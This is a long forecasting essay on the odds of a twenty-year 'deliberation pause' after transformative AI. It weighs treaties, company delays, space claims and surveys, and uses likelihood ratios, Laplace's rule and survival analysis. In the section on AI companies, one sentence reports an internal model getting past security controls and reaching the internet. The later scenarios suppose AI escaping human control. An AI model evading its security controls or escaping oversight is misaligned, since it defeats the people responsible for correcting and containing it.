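Israel's constitution may have been unfinished for longer than any other. The country's founders promised one by October 1948, and in 1950 parliament decided to write it a chapter at a time. It is still incomplete, but Israel has courts, elections and a set of Basic Laws, so its politicians can manage without it. Long deliberations in Myanmar and over the seabed also continued because the people who could end them could tolerate the existing situation. In such cases, the question can stay open for decades with little serious work on the answer. Anyone assessing a deliberation pause would need to check that its standing body was working on the question as well as meeting.

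The comparison with constitutions probably understates how long people might deliberate after AGI. Countries often write constitutions in a hurry because they need a working government. Ginsburg and colleagues note that about half of new constitutions come within three years of a war, coup or similar upheaval. Drafters can also expect later generations to correct their mistakes, which makes it reasonable to stop after a year. People deciding how to divide the galaxies would have more reason to take their time. But they would also be competing for a much larger prize, with no precedent to follow. Of the cases here, only the law of the sea negotiations, which lasted nine years, involved nearly all the world's governments.

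AI advisers might shorten the process less than their speed suggests. American officials drafted the basic form of Japan's 1946 constitution in a little over a week, but elections, debate and approval brought the total to eight months. The Council of Trent lasted eighteen years, but war and politics kept the bishops away for most of that time. The Seabed Authority's members have had decades to think about mining, and they still disagree about who should get the money and who should pay for the damage.

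## Which signs would show that a pause is coming or has begun?

Permit applications showed more than a year ahead that the wait over the seabed was at risk. There would probably also be signs before a deliberation pause began or failed, but other events look similar. Politicians and AI companies talked about slowing down throughout the autumn of 2026, and nearly all of them meant a pause for safety.

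### What makes a sign informative

If a deliberation pause has a 5% chance, it happens in 50 of 1,000 equally likely futures. A sign that appears in 60% of those 50 futures and in 20% of the other 950 would appear in 30 futures with a pause and 190 without one. A forecaster who sees the sign should therefore raise the chance of a pause from 5% to 30 out of 220, or about 14%.

A shortcut for this calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a sign appears when the event is coming than when it isn't. Here the ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, which is a chance of 3 in 22, or about 14% again.

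The absence of a sign is also evidence. In the same example, 20 of the futures with a pause and 760 of those without one lack the sign, so a forecaster who looks for it and doesn't find it should lower the probability of a pause from 5% to 2.6%. A sign's presence and its absence can change a forecast by very different amounts, as these invented cases show.

| Sign | Futures with a pause that have it | Other futures that have it | Likelihood ratio | 5% forecast if it appears | 5% forecast if it doesn't |
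|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals hold regular talks about AI | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| The example above | 60% | 20% | 3 | 14% | 2.6% |
| A president proposes a twenty-year wait before settling space | 30% | 1% | 30 | 61% | 3.6% |

Talks are almost a precondition for a pause, so their collapse would lower its probability more than their existence raises it. A presidential proposal would raise the probability greatly, but its absence lowers it only slightly, because most pauses could start without one. Nobody has the data to measure such ratios for a deliberation pause, so those below are rough judgements, except where they follow from forecasts already discussed.

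Forecasters also need to fix each threshold beforehand, so that nobody has to argue about whether an event meets it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that this was in none of the written statements released after the talks. It would therefore not meet a threshold that requires a signed text published by both governments, though without that threshold an optimist could call it an AI agreement between the two main powers.

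### Treaties and laws

Such a text, if it limited or monitored AI development, would be one of the more useful early signs, and it would be easy to check because governments publish most of their treaties and the United Nations keeps a register. In the earlier probability tree, any US-China AI treaty by 2040 raised the forecast from 5% to 9.5%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. A treaty limiting AGI before 2030 would have a ratio of almost 5. A frightening accident, or a shared wish to keep other countries out of the market, could also produce a treaty, so the ratios aren't higher.

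Negotiations for a treaty on space or on minds might have to start early. If they took nine years, as the law of the sea conference did, they would have to open at least four years before transformative AI arrives to meet the full question's deadline. If it arrives in 2040, roughly when Metaculus forecasters expect it, delegates would have to be meeting by 2036.

By early December 2026 the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no AI treaty. They set up both at a summit in Washington in September, calling the first the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds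 that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after which both kept building missiles for decades. Governments have as much reason to want such a channel if they intend to race as if they intend to stop. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. That could make the channel more useful, since it would give them some practice in exchanging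 facts that neither likes to admit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he didn't want to share a lead of at least a year. After Shenzhen he softened slightly, saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human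 control. A government could keep AI under human control while still developing it as fast as it can.

These remarks deserve less weight than they usually get, because Trump's views matter a great deal only if transformative AI arrives while he is in office. Americans will elect a president three more times before May 2040, and a successor may hold different views.

National laws can appear sooner than treaties. A law that stopped some activity until a public body had reported on whether to allow it would be a fairly good sign of a pause. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to twenty years in prison. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international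 agreements, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

Those odds have since improved somewhat. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says the Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections made safety laws more likely. Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026) reports that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December. His bill would create a safety pause that ends once officials have written their rules, and it would impose a ban with no plan to revisit the question. Its passage would therefore raise the forecast for a deliberation pause mainly by showing that a government can stop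 its own companies.

### Institutional freezes

Governments sometimes stop approving or funding an activity without passing a new law, as the United States did in 2014 when it halted funding for gain-of-function experiments. A similar freeze on one of the steps listed in the full question would be a sign of a deliberation pause. It should count if one of the three governments with the most AI computing power stops, for at least a year, either licensing mining beyond Earth or approving AI systems with permanently fixed values, and says it is doing so to decide what it wants.

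A licensing freeze of this kind might come a few years before any international pause, and licensing agencies and official gazettes would record it within days. The stated reason matters because a lawsuit, a budget dispute or a fatal accident can also stop an agency from issuing licences. If such a freeze occurs in 30% of futures with a pause and 3% of those without, it is ten times as likely in the first group, and seeing one would raise a 5% forecast of a pause to 34%. No government had announced such a freeze by early December 2026.

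An agreement between the United States and China to freeze claims in space, as the Antarctic Treaty does in Antarctica, would be nearly as informative. They could sign one long before settling space is practical, possibly just to avoid disputes over landing sites on the Moon. A ratio of about 8 seems reasonable.

The nearest proposal for AI comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. On 30 November he called for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar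 work by three and a half to five months. Those delays are far shorter than twenty years, but repeated extensions would turn the rule into a renewable pause, so the agency's use of that power is the main sign to watch.

If the United States grants The Metals Company its seabed permit in December, the forecast should fall, but only slightly, because the United States never joined the seabed convention and might behave differently under a treaty it had signed.

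### Bodies with a mandate to deliberate

A committee on the long-term future could be among the first visible signs of a pause. The UN General Assembly set up a committee on the seabed in December 1967, two years before it asked countries not to mine there and fifteen years before they had a convention. But governments also create committees to avoid acting, so to count as a sign, the body should have five years of funding from at least two of the main powers and a founding mandate to consider what people ought to do about space, the world order or the design of minds. Such a body might appear in 60% of futures with a pause and 15% of those without one, a likelihood ratio of 4.

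Nothing meets this threshold yet. The US-China dialogue exists to exchange views on "risks and benefits", and neither government has asked its participants to recommend anything about the distant future. In August 2025, the UN created a panel of 40 scientists and a regular meeting of governments on AI. The panel is supposed to summarise evidence about what AI does, which could inform a separate deliberation.

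Space policy may provide a useful sign sooner. A UN working group has been drafting principles on the use of space resources since 2022 and is due to finish in 2027. If its principles postpone claims until countries have agreed on how to share the resources, that would be stronger evidence of a coming pause than another statement about AI risk, even if nobody in the group has heard of the long reflection. If the principles confirm that companies may keep whatever they extract, a pause would look slightly less likely.

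American policy makes a strong international body unlikely for now. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in September that talks with China must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Other leaders called for pacing and coordination at September's UN meeting. Aguirre (2026), responding for an American group that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed these calls but said the situation needed practical solutions.

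### The conduct of AI companies

One sign of a pause would be a leading developer declaring a system safe, being able to make money from it, and still holding it back for six months because people hadn't decided whether they wanted it. That might happen in 20% of futures with a pause and 4% of those without one, so seeing it would multiply the odds of a pause by 5. The real motive could be weak demand or fear of lawsuits, so observers would want to see internal documents as well as the announcement. Withholding a dangerous product would be much weaker evidence, because a careful company would do that with or without a pause.

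Companies have done nothing like this so far, although they have delayed work for safety. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* says the pause followed an incident in which an internal model got past security controls and reached the internet. Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It wanted better protection against theft and more reliable behaviour from the model.

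Delays like these can sound more important than they are. Lifland, whose organisation models AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because smaller-scale research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If it did this throughout the run-up to superintelligence, Lifland would expect a delay of two to four weeks.

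Outsiders can't easily confirm even a short delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already listed the postponement as a risk for investors in its October share prospectus, and it released new models on 9 November. The article still accepts that the company rescheduled something, because a false prospectus would have legal consequences.

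Better evidence may come from evaluators working inside the companies, who could record when a training run began or confirm that a company was holding back a finished system. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked every developer to admit such evaluators. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, recommends similar steps.

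None of this commits the companies to stopping. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to lead on safety also draws other companies into the race to superintelligence.

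OpenAI has come closest to describing a deliberative purpose. *People must remain in control of the future*, which it published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would apply even if AI systems did exactly what they should, because people might still be unable to understand or control them. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become, which he called "a very deep question", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

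A safety pause normally ends once the technology works as intended, so a limit that continues after that is a step towards the idea of a deliberation pause. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. The limits would also rise as people became more capable, and they would leave anyone free to settle space. A likelihood ratio of about 1.3 seems right for the essay, which would raise a 5% forecast to 6.4%.

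### Computing power and investment

The full question requires the parties to control at least 90% of the world's AI computing power, and they can't show this unless someone has counted it. A shared American and Chinese register of AI chips covering that share would therefore be a sign of a coming pause, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 3. It would probably appear at least a year or two before a pause, because inspectors would need time to find existing chips. Governments might also build a register purely for a safety treaty or to catch smugglers.

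The United States is moving towards counting AI chips, but it is doing so to compete with China. The Business Times reports that lawmakers were negotiating at the end of November over whether a defence bill should require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Records kept under these measures would also help inspectors later. But China is unlikely to accept a register designed to keep it behind, so the measures are weak signs of a pause until both governments use one.

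Spending on AI is a poor indicator of whether a deliberation pause is coming. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Investors would presumably have paid less if they had expected a long safety pause, but they might not care about a deliberation pause, because companies could go on selling AI on Earth during it. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

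The shares of companies that planned to mine asteroids or build settlements would be much more useful. Suppose a share in one such company would be worth $100 without a pause and $20 with one. Investors who see a 5% chance of a pause should pay $96, and those who see a 25% chance should pay $80. A sudden fall across the whole industry, with no failed launch or drop in metal prices to explain it, could be a sign that well-informed people expected a treaty. In 2026 the industry is still too small and speculative for its share prices to be used this way.

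### Claims and launches in space

Most of the signs in space count against a pause. An important one would be a government granting a company or itself exclusive rights to part of the Moon, an asteroid or a planet for more than twenty years. Companies would then borrow money against those rights and fight any attempt to suspend them. If such a grant happens in 10% of futures with a pause and 40% of futures without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and seeing the grant would lower a 5% forecast of a pause to 1.3%.

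Forecasters can follow national licensing decisions and the UN's register of objects launched into space. Claims in space could give early warning, since they would probably appear years before anyone could settle there at scale, much as seabed permits preceded mining. Launches are harder to interpret, because a large rocket may carry a telescope, a weapon or the first load of mining equipment, and prestige has often been reason enough to send people to the Moon.

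No government claims to own territory in space, and nobody has mined there commercially. About ten people live in orbit at a time, compared with the 1,000 that the full question allows. But the law is becoming more favorable to claims. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have followed the United States in letting companies own what they extract. More than 60 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles that lets countries declare "safety zones" around their operations on the Moon. These zones are supposed to be temporary, but a country that kept renewing one would have something close to a claim.

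The United States and China are also each preparing to land astronauts on the Moon, China by 2030. This is a contest for status more than for resources, and a few research bases would be compatible with a pause. It would become a race to expand if both countries started adding capacity far beyond what research needs. One threshold would be three years in a row in which the mass they send beyond Earth orbit doubles. Probes that could copy themselves would be a stronger sign, since one launch might be enough to settle a great deal of space.

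### Public opinion

Public pressure can build long before governments act. In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, a decade before the International Whaling Commission voted for a halt. Campaigners spent that decade winning over voters and governments. Surveys could detect a similar movement for a deliberation pause if pollsters asked people whether they supported one.

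Pollsters have mostly asked about the danger of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults at around the same time. Of these, 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for the majority's view, but the wording of its questions alone is unlikely to explain such a wide margin.

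Someone who gives that answer may lose interest once scientists declare the technology safe. The statement goes a little further, because it also includes a requirement for strong public support before development resumes, which people could withhold for reasons other than safety. Even so, answers about danger probably have a ratio of only about 1.3, because they reflect worries about accidents and lost jobs that people would have whether or not a deliberation pause was coming.

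A better question would be, "If AI were safe and under control, should countries wait twenty years before settling space, so that people can decide how to share it?" If majorities in both the United States and China said yes in two surveys a year apart, that would be a sign with a ratio of about 2. The ratio is still low because people often support things in surveys that they won't pay for, and because Chinese respondents may be guarded with pollsters. No well-known survey has asked this question, so there is no reading for 2026.

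### Telling the two kinds of pause apart

The most revealing sign in any AI pause would be what happened after the people in charge of safety said that development could resume. If companies restarted training within months, it was a safety pause, but if the parties kept something on hold because they hadn't decided what they wanted, they would have begun to deliberate.

The halts to whaling and radioactive dumping both outlasted the scientific reviews they were meant to wait for. Signs of the same pattern in an AI moratorium could include replacing engineers on the review body with elected representatives, expanding the moratorium beyond computing to cover space or minds, or extending a deadline after AI systems pass the safety tests.

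A safety pause could also make deliberation less likely. After ten years of restrictions, voters might be impatient for what they had been promised, and leaders might have little goodwill left towards each other. Companies barred from training larger models could spend the time building rockets. On balance, a safety pause still seems to make deliberation more likely, because it would leave behind inspectors and a habit of compliance, but nobody has enough evidence to justify a ratio above 3.

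A permanent ban, a government's promise to obey an AI system, or a freeze imposed by one dominant country would be a sign against a deliberation pause, even if it resembled one. Trump's remark after Shenzhen suggests he believes that the winner of the AI race takes everything. Leaders who believe this will find it hard to promise their rivals a share.

### Once a pause has begun

The start of a pause would be public, since the parties must declare what they are suspending and why. Such a declaration would be strong evidence but far from conclusive. In the earlier example of interim questions, a pause in force after five years has a likelihood ratio of about 20, which raises the forecast from 5.4% to 54%. Observers could learn more from what the parties gave up, because a government that cancelled a settlement mission it had already paid for would be more believable than one that renounced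 a mission it had never planned.

After that, the evidence would come mostly from routine business. Forecasters could check whether the standing body published its reports on time and kept its budget after a change of government. They could also count the votes each time the parties renewed the suspension, because a shrinking majority would show trouble before a defeat. The first accusation of cheating would be an especially good test. If the parties investigated it together and stayed in the agreement, that would show the pause could survive the false alarms that inspectors are bound to raise.

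Past moratoriums suggest how much warning the world would get before a pause collapsed. President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, but twenty months passed before any country that had promised to stop tested again. Japan gave about six months' notice before it left the International Whaling Commission. But the Soviet Union gave less than two days' notice before it resumed testing in 1961, and it must have been preparing in secret for months. Monitors would therefore need to use satellites and inspections to look for stockpiles of rockets or mining machines, as well as watching for announcements.

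If a party gave formal notice that it was leaving, a likelihood ratio of 0.1 would cut a 54% forecast to about 10%. If the parties instead adopted the standing body's conclusions early, the question would still resolve "no", though this would be a more welcome ending.

The table lists the main signs by stage. For signs that appear before a pause begins, the ratios compare futures with a twenty-year pause to all other futures. For later signs, they compare pauses that last twenty years with pauses that don't. A ratio below 1 is evidence against a twenty-year pause.

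| Stage | Sign and threshold | Where to look | What else could cause it | Rough ratio | Reading in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | US and China sign and publish a text limiting or monitoring AI | Treaty registers | A frightening accident | 2 | No; dialogue and incident channel only |
| Before | A leading government freezes a listed step for a year in order to decide | Gazettes, licensing agencies | Lawsuits, budget disputes | 10 | No |
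| Before | US and China agree that new activity in space can't strengthen claims | Treaty registers | Avoiding quarrels over landing sites | 8 | No; UN principles due in 2027 |
| Before | Two main powers fund a body on the long-term future for five years | Founding documents, budgets | A wish to put off action | 4 | No |
| Before | A leading developer withholds a system it calls safe for six months | Company statements, evaluators | Weak demand, legal risk | 5 | No; OpenAI proposes limits but hasn't set one |
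| Before | Shared register covers 90% of AI computing power | Agreements, inspection reports | A safety treaty, smuggling | 3 | No; Congress is considering chip tracking |
| Before | Majorities in the US and China would wait even if AI were safe | Repeated surveys | Cheap support for a distant cause | 2 | No known survey |
| Before | A government grants exclusive rights in space for over twenty years | Licences, national laws | Attracting investors | 0.25 | No; four countries let companies own what they extract |
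| Before | Mass sent beyond Earth orbit doubles yearly for three years | UN register, launch data | Science, defence, prestige | 0.5 | No sign of it yet |
| At the start | Qualifying suspension in force five years after transformative AI | The parties' declaration, judges | Parties that expect to leave early | 20 | Too early |
| At the start | A party cancels a settlement mission it has paid for | Budgets, contracts | Cost overruns | 2 | Too early |
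| Under way | Standing body reports on time and keeps its budget | Its reports and accounts | Bureaucratic habit | 1.5 | Too early |
| Under way | Parties investigate an accusation together and stay in | Inspectors' reports | A minor accusation | 2 | Too early |
| Ending | Rockets or mining machines accumulate beyond permitted needs | Satellites, inspectors | Defence against asteroids | 0.3 | Too early |
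| Ending | A party gives notice that it will leave | Official statements | Bargaining for better terms | 0.1 | Too early |
| Ending | Parties adopt the body's conclusions before twenty years are up | Votes, treaty changes | Pressure to finish quickly | Near 0 | Too early |

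## How would a forecaster put a number on it?

A forecaster needs a starting probability before using the signs in the table to decide how far to move it. Most of the examples so far started from the Metaculus forecast of 5%. A forecaster can also get a starting probability by counting past cases, or by estimating the probability of each necessary step and multiplying the estimates. In the forecast below, only the counts come from history. The probabilities that require judgment are illustrative, and readers can replace any they disagree with and recalculate the result.

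### Counting past cases

If we ignore breaches, twelve of the restraints discussed earlier lasted at least twenty years and seven didn't. The halt on mirror life is too recent to count either way. Forecasters often turn such counts into probabilities with Laplace's rule, which puts the chance that the next case will succeed at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if *k* out of *n* past cases succeeded. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three successes in three attempts give 80% instead of 100%. For twelve successes in nineteen cases, it gives 13/21, or 62%.

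That is far too high for a deliberation pause, because many of those restraints had other causes. The Ming emperors, for example, stopped sending fleets because they wanted the money for other things. Only eight of the nineteen began as a wait while people negotiated or decided, leaving out the Moon Agreement, which the leading space powers never joined. Of those eight, only the wait over seabed mining went twenty years without a known breach while the question stayed open. Laplace's rule then gives 2/10, or 20%. With only eight cases, this estimate is very uncertain, and the same calculation gives a 90% chance that the true rate is between 4% and 43%.

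The choice of reference class often matters less than it does for a deliberation pause. *Base rates and reference classes* asks how likely Joe Biden was, 288 days into his presidency, to finish his term. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 earlier terms, or 84%. Excluding the five who had left office by then raised the figure to 92%, and life tables for a man of 78 gave 85%. A forecaster would have done well with any of the three. For a deliberation pause, the classes disagree widely. At most one of 148 constitution-making processes lasted twenty years, which gives 2/150, or 1.3%, by Laplace's rule.

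It isn't obvious what counts as one case. The United States and the Soviet Union began signing limits on their long-range nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*. The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). A forecaster could count New START alone, as a restraint that failed after fifteen years, or treat the whole series of treaties as one restraint that lasted about half a century, with gaps.

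Laplace's rule is least reliable for things that have never happened. Only one other past change, the invention of farming, was as large as the industrial revolution. Neither led to a worldwide pause, so the rule gives a 1/4, or 25%, chance that the next such change will. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the rule starts from a 50% chance before any evidence, and two cases are too few to bring that down to a sensible level. It recommends choosing a lower starting probability based on similar cases or common sense. A report for Open Philanthropy on when AGI will arrive takes this approach.

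A base rate is therefore only a starting point. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* found that Metaculus forecasts did much better than forecasts made by applying a version of the rule to earlier questions in the same categories.

### Pauses that are still going

Of the nine pauses that began as a wait, counting mirror life, two are still running. The halt on mirror life can't fairly be counted as a success or a failure yet. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. They call these patients "right-censored", meaning that they know how long each patient has survived so far but not the total.

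The standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier method, which *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains with ten imaginary patients. Each time a case ends, we multiply the running survival estimate by the share of cases still under observation that continued. A censored case counts as a survivor until our observation of it stops, and then drops out of the calculation. The table applies this method to the nine pauses. We count a pause as ended when somebody openly breaks it, when people resume the activity, or when a permanent ban replaces it.

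| Pause | Length in years | How it ended | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | Under 1 | Norway kept whaling | 89% |
| Recombinant DNA | 0.6 | Work resumed | 78% |
| Mirror life | About 2 so far | Still running | 78% |
| First nuclear test halt | 2.8 | Soviet Union resumed testing | 65% |
| Heritable genome editing | 3.0 | He Jiankui broke it | 52% |
| Gain-of-function | 3.2 | Funding resumed | 39% |
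| Radioactive dumping | 10.8 | Became a ban | 26% |
| Antarctic mining | 14 | Became a ban | 13% |
| Seabed mining | 57 so far | Still running | 13% |

The estimated chance that a pause lasts twenty years is 13%. Leaving out mirror life lowers it only to 12.5%. The definition of an ending matters much more, because the estimate rises to 39% if a pause that turns into a ban counts as continuing. If an American company starts mining the international seabed next year, the twenty-year estimate won't change, because the wait for seabed mining has already lasted well over twenty years.

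The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a censored case faces the same risks as the others, and that recent cases are as likely to survive as old ones. Neither assumption is safe here. For example, scientists gave up much less by not creating mirror bacteria than the Soviet Union did by not testing nuclear bombs.

Ignoring cases that are still running distorts an estimate more when there are many of them. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, studied 7,966 international agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. About 20% had ended when his data stopped, after an average of 7.3 years. The rest were still in force, so a forecaster who counted only the ended agreements would be wrong to expect an agreement to last about seven years. Across all the agreements, the average time under observation was 15.3 years. If we assume a constant risk, about 1.3% of agreements would end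 each year, and 77% would last twenty years.

The form of an agreement also matters. Nyarko estimates that a typical agreement would have a 15% chance of breaking down during the period he studied if two-thirds of the Senate had approved it as a treaty, and a 50% chance if the president had made it as an executive agreement, which doesn't need that majority. A forecaster should therefore give a lower estimate to a pause that rests on one president's signature. Most of these agreements covered routine business that neither side had much reason to abandon, so 77% is probably too high for a pause on settling space. The 13% may be too low, because it includes halts that scientists had no power to enforce.

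When we use Laplace's rule to forecast whether a single ongoing pause will last, the answer depends on what we count as a trial. The halt on mirror life has lasted about two years. If each trial is two years long, the rule gives the halt an 18% chance of lasting another eighteen years. With yearly trials the chance is 14%, and with monthly trials it is 10%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) solves this with a formula that doesn't depend on the unit of time. If a pause has lasted *T* years without a breach, the chance that it lasts another *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For mirror life, that is 1/(1 + 18/2), or 10%.

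The pause on seabed mining has lasted 57 years, so the same formula gives it a 74% chance of lasting another twenty. A forecaster who knows that a mining company expects an American permit within weeks should give a much lower number. The formula's estimate can also be too low. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it works badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait, as there was with mirror bacteria, which the experts who warned about them thought nobody could make for at least ten years.

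### What the lists leave out

People compile lists of restraint by searching for examples of it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which somebody held back, and AI Impacts lists all three that it has investigated as continuing today. Laplace's rule would turn three out of three into 80%, but a list selected this way can't show how often people resist temptation. It does suit the project's purpose, which is to learn under what circumstances they resist.

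Nobody keeps a list of the times when people had reason to wait and went ahead. Railways, television and social media all changed society in ways that were hard to reverse, and no government held them back for decades to think about it. Suppose, for illustration, that for each of the eight pauses with a known outcome, there were nine unrecorded occasions when people had good reason to wait and didn't. Eight waits in eighty occasions give an 11% chance that a wait starts at all. One long wait in eighty gives a 2.4% chance that a wait starts and lasts twenty years. With 99 unrecorded occasions for each pause instead of nine, the chance of a twenty-year wait falls to 0.25%.

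Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, thinks the bias runs the other way. He argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget the machines that nobody built. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, and governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though many still need checking. One of his examples is the Tokugawa ban on firearms, though later historians have rejected the popular account of it.

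He is probably right that people underestimate restraint in general. But in most of his cases, one government dropped a project because of cost, risk or internal quarrels. Hardly any involve rivals who stopped together to decide what they wanted, so adding his cases would raise the 62% but barely change the 20%.

A better list would start from proposals. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* has a dataset of all the arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with the date each took effect, if it did. A researcher could use it to count how many proposals never took effect, though the count would still leave out agreements that nobody proposed.

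### A chain of four conditions

For a deliberation pause to follow transformative AI, people must still be in control of events, the main powers must want to wait, they must agree on terms, and the pause must last twenty years. We can estimate the chance of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the estimates. The table gives three illustrative sets of inputs.

| Condition | Central | Favourable | Sceptical |
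|---|---|---|---|
| People still steer events | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The main powers want to wait | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| They agree | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The pause lasts twenty years | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All four | 1.1% | 9.6% | 0.04% |
| The last three only | 1.8% | 12% | 0.1% |

The bottom row gives the answer to the full question, which is void if people lose control. The row above it gives the overall chance of a pause after transformative AI.

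A forecaster who holds the central set thinks there is a 40% chance that people lose control. This is more pessimistic than Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. The forecaster also expects most leaders to see no need for delay once AI works, and most negotiations to fail over shares or inspections. They give a pause a 40% chance of lasting twenty years, which implies a 4.5% chance each year that it ends. That 40% is between the 13% for past pauses and the 77% for American agreements, and close to the 39% for pauses that either continued or became bans.

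In the favourable set, engineers will probably make AI safe, and the effort will leave governments with inspectors and some trust in each other. Power is still widely spread when transformative AI arrives, so no government is sure of winning. The parties have already agreed to freeze claims in space, and they lose little by waiting. Once they have agreed to pause, there is a 2.5% chance each year that they break the agreement.

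A sceptic thinks AI will probably escape control. If it doesn't, one country or company will probably have a lead it doesn't want to give up, and its leaders will be confident in their values. Rivals won't believe the few leaders who do want to wait. The sceptic gives any agreed pause a 7.7% chance of collapsing each year, because cheaper technology will let more people break it.

These two people's estimates differ by a factor of 240, although neither holds an extreme opinion about any single step. With the central inputs, the chance that a pause starts, given that people are still in charge, is 0.15 × 0.3, or 4.5%. This is close to the Metaculus forecast of 5%, but the match is weak support for the estimate because the inputs are illustrative and the two questions differ.

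### Do long chains push estimates too low?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, he listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

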